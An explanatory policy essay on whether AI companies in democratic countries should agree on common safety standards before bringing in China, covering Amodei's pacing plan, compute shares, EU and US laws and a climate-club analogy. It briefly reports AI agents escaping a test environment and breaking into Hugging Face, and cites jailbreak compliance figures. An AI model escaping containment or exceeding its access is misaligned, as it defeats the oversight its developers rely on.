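# Common AI safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and the problem of extending them to non-democratic governments

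## The companies, the governments and the rules in question

Roughly a dozen companies, usually called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Nearly all are American or Chinese. They have no common safety standards, meaning rules on testing, security, monitoring and release that several developers agree to follow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on such standards first, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Some critics would include China from the start, while others would have the United States stay ahead without an agreement.

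### Who builds frontier models, and where

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has experts grade eight leading companies on safety for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers all five American developers, along with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Models from three other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi, outscored Mistral's newest in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

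That Mistral model was nonetheless the best from any country other than the United States and China, so France has a frontier developer only if the term is defined generously. Britain has one only if Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company, counts as British. Canada and the United Arab Emirates are further back. According to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), they were among just 11 countries with any model on the scoreboard of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in August.

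The Gulf states matter more for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries, including Britain, France, Canada and the Gulf states. The American share of new supply is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch's yearly figures as 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Many articles still quote 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which come from Epoch AI's estimate for large chip clusters in May 2025.

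The distribution of AI compute looks different when measured by ownership instead of location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate of smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which its author considers accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The Chinese share is therefore less certain than the American share, which is fairly firm. Neither share directly measures frontier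 development, since most AI compute probably goes to other uses.

### What a safety standard has to specify

A rule might require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Two companies could both follow this rule and do quite different things, because it leaves at least five questions open.

A safety rule has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have tended to decide this by training compute, which a developer knows before any test begins. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law of 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶. The European threshold would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but California's would not. Training compute is also an imprecise measure of danger. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other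 AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Japan's Sakana AI claims its Fugu Ultra performs at the level of Anthropic's Mythos model by using American companies' models as interchangeable parts. A threshold based on training compute could miss such a system.

Safety tests also differ in what they measure. A written exam in virology is easy to run and measures knowledge. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, half of them with the model's help, comes much closer to measuring the actual concern but takes far longer. Other tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition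 with China, fairly cites that result as a sign of weak safety practice, though it reveals little about how much biology the model knows.

The rule also needs a failing score. Even a search engine gives some help, so the drafters have to choose a baseline and decide how much help beyond it counts as failing. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for talks between governments and AI companies, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution. They share no benchmark, and he says they shift their thresholds as competition intensifies.

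In a safety evaluation, the tester could be the developer, a firm it hires, a government institute or an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company. Not all developers publish their results. According to Anthropic, which competes with them, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers published any safety evaluation results in 2025, and none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The developers that published nothing may still have run tests, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

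The last part of a standard is the consequence of failing it. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters, restrict access to vetted customers or delay release. But a developer that publishes the model's weights, the numerical files that anyone can then download and run, has fewer options because users can remove the safeguards. For these open-weight models, which Chinese companies often release, the only consequence with much effect is withholding the model.

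A rule that applies only when a model is released would not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One of them was an unreleased model with its refusals reduced.

### Pledges, standards, laws and agreements between states

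The same rule about biological weapons can take four legal forms, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company that makes it | The company itself, under pressure from critics and staff | The thresholds that developers set for themselves |
| Industry standard | Member companies | The standards body, by expelling members or withdrawing a certificate | The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan |
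| National or state law | Companies that do business in the territory | Regulators and courts | California's law of 2025 |
| Agreement between states | Governments, which must then bind their own companies | Usually only the other parties, by ending their own restraint | The US–Chinese understanding of November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons |

Companies can make and drop safety pledges quickly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew stronger. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's assessment with a C+. Companies have also clearly reversed their positions on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned it, but between 2024 and 2026 all four began seeking defence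 partnerships. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is also a voluntary pledge, despite its official setting.

Law is harder to abandon, but it does not guarantee good practice. Mistral is subject to the European Union's rules, which are among the strictest anywhere, and it finished last in the same index. In the United States, the states have done much of the lawmaking. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), written by the sponsors of what they consider the three strongest state laws, says that recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies should serve as a warning. A state law can apply to a foreign company that sells in the state, but not to a model that a foreign company trains and uses at home. Covering those models requires an agreement between governments.

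### Why slowing down alone may achieve little

Suppose one developer spends six more months on safety work for its next model while its rivals carry on. Customers move to whichever model is best, investors and researchers follow them, and a rival reaches the same capability at about the time the cautious company would have without the delay. The delay barely postpones the danger, and the company now in front is one that worried about it less.

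A government that slows all its own companies keeps them from losing ground to each other, but they can still lose ground to foreign competitors. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese developers are closely matched, governments may hesitate to regulate at all for fear of falling behind.

The strength of this reasoning depends on how close the rivals are and how they keep up. If they advance largely by copying the leader, they will slow down when the leader does. Anthropic maintains that Chinese developers have stayed close partly by distillation, which means training their models on the output of American ones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation can account for how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 is. If Ball is right, an American pause would hold China back less than Anthropic's account implies.

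Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. An agreement then needs checks and penalties, since each party would gain by cheating. If each side would instead prefer to hold back as long as it could be sure the others would too, the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game, and reliable information about the other side's intentions may be most of what an agreement needs. Which game describes AI companies is an open question, and the answer may differ between companies.

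### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on this problem. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask for a slowdown now, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

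akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names that day, when it held 1,134 people: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later found 1,324. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes sympathetic replies from OpenAI and Anthropic as companies. All this is good evidence of worry inside four American companies, and above all inside one of them. It is no evidence about opinion in Beijing or Hangzhou.

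The signatories' published comments show little agreement beyond the text itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considers the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding regulation now. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, worries that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands.

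They also disagree about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expects coordination among American companies to be feasible, perhaps even straightforward, and considers an arms race with China the larger threat. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google says that China has shown that it wants to cooperate on safety and would do so. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, describes what amounts to an assurance game, in which coordination becomes possible once people in both countries see that the others want to slow down too.

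### What counts as democratic

A proposal that starts with companies in democratic countries needs a way to decide which countries are democratic. The usual minimum is a government that voters choose in free, competitive elections. Several organisations publish yearly ratings. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores political rights and civil liberties and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden uses the judgments of thousands of country experts to classify countries as liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies or closed autocracies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business, publishes an index that includes a category for "flawed" democracies.

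The democracy indices all class China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the countries at the centre of the argument, as undemocratic. They disagree about India and Singapore, which V-Dem has in recent years classed as electoral autocracies, Freedom House as Partly Free, and the Economist Intelligence Unit as flawed democracies. Both countries have companies that build their own models, and Singapore already belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, alongside Japan, France and Canada. In its paper on China, Anthropic avoids the difficulty by naming Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States as examples of democracies and concentrating on the Chinese Communist Party as the authoritarian case.

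The label is hardest to apply when a company and its computers are in different countries. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are partners in a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to an unsigned overview at molodetz.nl. The developer is American. The chips also need American approval, because the United States extended its export controls to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2023, as the researcher Lennart Heim notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The land, the power supply and the police are Emirati. An American company can apply its own testing rules at such a site, but rules on physical security depend partly on the host country.

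In the reverse case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, legally uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider, NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports. Standards based on where a company is headquartered would cover the American company in Abu Dhabi but not ByteDance in Malaysia. If the standards were based on location instead, they would exclude Abu Dhabi and would cover the Malaysian site only if the drafters classed Malaysia as a democracy.

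## The case for starting with companies in democratic countries

Borderline cases such as Abu Dhabi are a smaller problem for this view than they may seem, because nearly every company it would start with is American. Amodei (2026) set out the plan on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two developments changed his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which he believes has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board.

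The incident did little damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend.

### The three steps

In the plan's first step, evaluators embedded in every frontier developer check whether the company follows the safety practices it announces. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. The second step is "democratic coordination", in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step is "global coordination" with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with serious attention to verifying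 compliance.

Companies in democratic countries could coordinate in different ways. Holland & Knight describes a system of checkpoints in which a model that shows a certain capability, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities at a given success rate, must pass certain alignment checks before its developer can go further. The companies could also limit the amount of training compute, the kind of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint slows only developers that cannot pass it, so a company with good safety research might barely be delayed, whereas a cap on compute slows every company, including those that have done their safety work. Amodei acknowledges that some of this would need the government to mediate or to waive competition law.

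The head of Anthropic proposes four levels of global coordination, which the Bulgarian news report *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* (24 часа) lists from easiest to hardest. Governments would first ban plainly dangerous uses of AI, then agree on common tests before release, then on a limit to the speed of recursive self-improvement, and finally on a broad slowdown or pause, which he considers unlikely in the near future. The Indian Express gives a ban on AI help with biological weapons as an example of the narrow agreements he would try first.

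Amodei writes that the steps need not come strictly in order, so the plan is less rigid than the phrase "democracies first" suggests. The steps allow an early agreement with China on biological weapons, for example. The argument is only that the demanding rules, the ones that slow a company down, can start in democratic countries.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, restates the steps with some changes. It describes democratic coordination as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. In September, the plan was for companies to coordinate and governments to help. Global coordination has narrowed to the United States and China, and the same sentence now includes "holding the line on export controls", the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Amodei also welcomes the incident-reporting hotline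 that the White House set up with China in September, which means some global coordination had begun before democratic coordination was in place.

Most of the second essay outlines proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that ties capabilities to safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, and that the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes the earlier September essay as calling regulation of all American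 frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers unwilling companies. In practice, "companies in democratic countries" means American companies under American law, with room for others later.

### Why begin with democracies

An agreement among the five main American developers needs few signatures, and the leading group may be even smaller. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the field and that the others will struggle to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the September essay within two days, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. A dozen companies in several countries would be unlikely to respond that fast. But Aditya Sinha, a policy professional, points out in the New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's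 speed?* that the endorsements required no sacrifice, since none of them named a rate of progress. The agreement also needs few signatures because it leaves out the competitors most likely to undercut it.

The five American developers also share a legal system, so one act of Congress could bind them all and one set of courts could interpret it. Coordination among several democracies would still help, though less. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects international coordination to let companies comply with compatible standards while regulators learn from each other how to measure risks. It would also help police and intelligence services track, for example, terrorists who use AI to work on biological weapons. These services already share secrets with only some governments, so this part of the argument does not depend on any theory of democracy.

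A stronger claim is that cheating is harder to hide in a democracy. An engineer who sees a company skip a test can tell a journalist or a regulator, and an evaluator can publish findings that embarrass the company. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, little more than a month after the agents escaped, and rivals and legislators were soon arguing over the details. No comparable public account exists for a Chinese developer, though the reason could be fewer incidents or less disclosure. An agreement also needs more than exposure, because companies have weakened their pledges even as critics documented it for years.

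Independent courts can obstruct an agreement as well as enforce one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that on 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint draws almost entirely on the executives' public statements. If a Chinese ministry told its companies to slow down, it would probably not face such a suit.

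### How much time the lead can buy

The argument depends most on the American lead. In Amodei's view, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects take the lead. Amodei expects that Chinese developers would then run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if no disaster followed, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

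The November essay estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the extracts in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei would like an extra year or two, but using up the entire lead would provide a year at most. If the proposed 90-day waiting period set its developer back by the full 90 days for each new model, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead, and four would use up a twelve-month one. The actual delay would be shorter, since a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Still, democracies acting alone cannot gain the time he asks for unless the lead grows or China slows down as well.

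He wants to widen the lead through tighter export controls, an end to remote use of overseas data centres from China, better protection of model weights, and measures against distillation. The Indian Express reports his view that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. But the swarm that worries him could arrive within a year, so the room for caution might be greatest well after the first danger arrives.

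Two critics challenge the premise on other grounds. Bauschard argues that a country can be ahead on benchmarks but behind on factories, energy or robots, and that a few months' advantage in models may not translate into military domination. If so, a small Chinese lead would matter little too, and democracies could slow down by more than Amodei allows. The New Indian Express relies on a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, which is the case Amodei fears. According to Sinha, the laggard in this model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its supply of chips does not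 have that effect. If the model is right, evidence about accidents could do more to slow China than export controls would. But a model this simple cannot settle how Beijing would behave.

### AI-powered repression

The remaining premise concerns power more than accidents. Even if the safety problems were solved everywhere, Amodei would still worry about who owned the AI, because he expects it to become the main source of military and economic strength. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, 10 million of whom could work on military strategy and another 10 million on drones. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Inside a country, an automated drone army could replace the soldiers on whom repression has always relied, and it might not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes do. Surveillance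 models could infer every citizen's private opinions from data that governments can already obtain.

On this reasoning, an agreement that admitted an authoritarian government on equal terms could make AI safer while making political conditions worse. It might stop a model from helping terrorists but leave the state free to use the model against its own citizens. People who want to include China from the start usually treat the risk of accidents as separable from these political harms. Amodei does not, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between the two camps.

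Democratic governments could also misuse AI, so the premise does not favour every democracy at all times. Euronews' *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (2026) reports that Amodei's January essay listed competitive democracies and AI companies themselves among the actors who could misuse the technology. In his June essay, he asks the United States to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and to stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk. In a CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggests some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. He seems to want checks on power. Elections are a rough sign of such checks, and the Obsolete article complains that nobody voted on whether to build these systems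 in the first place.

### How the coalition is supposed to grow

Limiting the agreement to today's democracies would leave out the second-largest AI power. In his June essay, Amodei therefore proposes a coalition that draws in other countries by making membership attractive and exclusion a disadvantage. Economists call such a group a club, meaning that its members follow shared rules and receive benefits that outsiders are denied.

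Chips and the machines that make them would move freely within the coalition but be withheld from outsiders. Members would coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI, help each other through job losses, and defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI. To spread the benefits, he suggests common approval procedures for AI-designed drugs. Ideologically close democracies would join first, followed by countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards. Each state would keep authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, the democracies would at least be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the countries that stayed outside.

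The coalition needs some countries mainly for their role in the chip supply chain, not for their frontier developers. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. None of the three has a developer in the same class as OpenAI, but the United States could not deny supply to anyone for long without them. In January, Amodei called chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and said that blocking them was perhaps the most important single action available. His November essay backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, three bills in Congress with that aim, according to the newsletter thezvi.

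The standard economic analysis of whether a club like this would attract members is about carbon. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, attributed the repeated failure of climate treaties to free-riding. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage gets about a tenth of the benefit when it cuts its own emissions but pays the whole cost, so it does better by letting others cut.

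Nordhaus's remedy was a club whose members all charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated whether each would gain by joining or leaving, given what the others did. A coalition counted as stable if no region would gain by changing its choice. He repeated this for carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%.

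Suppose, for illustration, that joining would cost a region $8 billion a year after counting its share of the climate benefit, and that it exports $500 billion of goods a year to members. A 1% tariff would cost it very roughly $5 billion, so it stays out. A 2% tariff would cost it about $10 billion, so it joins. Each region that joins enlarges the club's market and makes staying outside more expensive for the rest.

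In Nordhaus's results, no effective club survived without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of around 2% was enough to bring in all or nearly all of the 15 regions. At $50 the tariff had to be higher, and at $100 even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, left the club well short of full membership. So the more the rules cost to follow, the larger the penalty needed to hold a large club together.

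The comparison supports Amodei's basic design, since a coalition that offered only shared values would resemble the club without tariffs. It gives less support to his list of conditions. Testing models for biological risks before release is a small burden, like a low carbon price, but limiting the pace of progress is a large one, especially for a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power. Members must also reject AI-powered repression, and a ruling party that depends on surveillance may see that as a threat to its survival, which no denial of chips could outweigh. Nordhaus's club, by contrast, was open to any region that charged the carbon price, whatever its form of government.

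Two assumptions in the carbon model also fit chips badly. Moderate tariffs are a believable threat because they slightly benefit the countries that impose them, whereas an export ban costs the sellers revenue. Nordhaus also assumed no retaliation, but China has already retaliated over chips by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The penalty may also weaken as Chinese companies learn to make more of their own chips, though it will remain substantial as long as they lag behind Nvidia.

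A club that controls chips should have the most influence over countries that want a lot of compute but cannot make the chips themselves, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India. That influence would be useful because it would stop frontier development from moving to places with weaker rules, but it would not by itself bring in China. Chip controls also cause resentment. Sinha points out that for a country in third place, as he considers India to be, every tool for slowing China slows everyone else too.

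### Where democratic governments disagree

So far, democracies have not acted much like a coalition. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The declaration contained no safety standard, so the refusals are weak evidence of whether those governments would accept one. But a government's political system poorly predicted whether it signed. In its statement on the summit, Anthropic called for governments to go further and enforce transparency about companies' safety plans.

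The plan's larger omission is Europe. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the September essay never mentions Europe, although much of what Amodei asks for has been European law since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The EU left these duties unchanged when it simplified its AI rules in the summer of 2026.

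A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that signing is voluntary and that the European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter is the closest thing frontier developers in democratic countries have to a common safety standard, and four of the five American developers accepted it without a waiver from competition law. However, it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and an agreement to do that would need a waiver.

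| Arrangement | Legal force | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Law, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but accepted as showing compliance with the Act | A safety framework, and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Published in July 2025 |
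| California's SB 53 | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | Public answers to a common questionnaire | Open since February 2025; 20 organisations reported in the first round |
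| Network of AI safety institutes | None over companies | Nothing directly; the institutes compare and develop tests | Founded in November 2024, renamed in December 2025 |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the G7 framework, which grew out of talks that Japan led in Hiroshima in 2023. Its questionnaire makes companies' practices easier to compare, but nobody checks the answers and no score counts as failing. The institutes have more technical skill and have tested models jointly, but their politics have shifted. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were mostly democracies, but they included Singapore and Kenya, which Freedom House rates only Partly Free, so the network never had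 a strict democratic test for entry.

The European and American laws differ most over models that nobody outside the company can use. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before a model goes on the market, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside it. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Amodei's November outline would also apply risk assessment to internal training.

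In the United States, the dispute is over who should make the rules. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Opponents want a federal law to replace the states' rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for harmonised legal frameworks and lasting institutions instead of isolated interventions, which could suit either side. President Trump is a bigger obstacle to the plan than this dispute. He has called fear of AI a hoax, and InfoCom reports that he cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. His government would have to grant the waiver, lead the coalition and negotiate with Beijing. The September accord and the hotline suggest that he can be partly persuaded.

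The existing laws also classify companies differently from Amodei's plan. The EU's duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are, so Alibaba and DeepSeek must run the same tests as OpenAI if they offer models of that class there. California's law doesn't distinguish between companies by political system either. Democracies have thus already started to set rules for some Chinese companies as a condition of access to their markets, without waiting for Beijing to join an agreement. It is less clear how well they can enforce those rules against a company with no staff or assets in the country.

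### One safety report for several governments

The laws differ more in their politics than in the documents they require. Under the European code and the California and New York laws, a developer must write a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, which results would trigger extra safeguards, how it protects the model's weights and who inside the company is responsible. It must also describe how it applied the framework to each new model. New York's legislature revised the RAISE Act to follow California's text closely, so one framework can largely serve both states. With some additions, it could also meet the European code, and it would cover much of the G7 questionnaire.

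Some differences would disappear if a company always followed the stricter rule. The European threshold for training compute is a tenth of California's, so a developer that reported on every model above the European threshold would also cover every model above California's. A company could likewise follow the strictest deadline for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, and the European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Confidentiality rules are harder to reconcile. California requires companies to publish their documents on a public website, while the EU's AI Office receives a fuller report that the company need not publish in full. A company would need one complete report and a public version with the sensitive parts removed.

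None of these laws, as enacted, lets a company comply by submitting what it filed under another country's law. The EU comes closest, because a developer that has not signed the code may show by other adequate means that it complies, and could offer its American documents as evidence. California can accept compliance with a federal standard for reporting incidents, if the federal government creates a suitable one. Democratic governments could expand both provisions without a treaty and without resolving their disagreement over pacing, so this is the easiest part of democratic coordination to attempt.

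A single report could also become something lawyers write for regulators while the company bases its real decisions on another document. Anthropic already has both a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, and its own Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and keep another "for real". An evaluator inside the company could compare the two, which is one reason Amodei puts evaluators ahead of common standards.

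## The case for including China and other governments from the start

Most of Amodei's critics who favor including China from the start agree that democracies should coordinate. They object to postponing the hard negotiations with China, because an early agreement would cover more of the danger and governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to write.

### Dangers that cross borders

A pandemic started with an AI model's help would spread to every country, and uncontrolled AI agents could too. Jordan Ryan (2026) responds to Amodei's June essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written on behalf of the Toda Peace Institute, a research body. He points out that a biological weapon would threaten people whichever side their government had taken, and concludes that rules for such risks must be global to work.

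Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. Strict rules that eliminated the American risk would cut the total to 5%. But if Chinese developers hurried to exploit the American pause and doubled their own risk, the total would be 10%, slightly higher than at the start. The real shares of the risk are probably unequal, since American developers are ahead and tend to meet new dangers first, but the critics' argument gets stronger as that lead shrinks.

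Both Chinese and American models acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations in 2026. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among them, alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Chinese models are also widely used outside China. The Korean article *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* (OhmyNews) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. In the first week of September, Chinese models handled about 57 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that passed through OpenRouter, or 49%. Its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, so this figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Perplexity among the American companies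 that use Chinese models. A standard for American developers alone would not cover those models, even when an American business runs them.

In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, outlines a permanent dialogue between the two governments rather than a world body. It would deal only with dangers that threaten both countries and that neither can prevent alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation, biological catastrophe and uncontrolled AI systems. Officials would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. Neither country would have to change its political system or trust the other much. Bishop, who drafted the proposal with an AI model, doubts that politics will allow it.

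### Consent and containment

Ryan argues that managing these risks requires inspectors who can see where the risks are and rules that those bound by them regard as legitimate, and that a coalition of democracies would struggle with both. He prefers the nuclear precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

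That precedent helps him less than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union did write the treaty together, but China joined only in 1992, 24 years after signing opened. China also entered the World Trade Organization in 2001, after 15 years of negotiation, under rules that other countries had largely written. So a government can come to accept rules it did not write, if membership is valuable enough to it. But both cases took far longer than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

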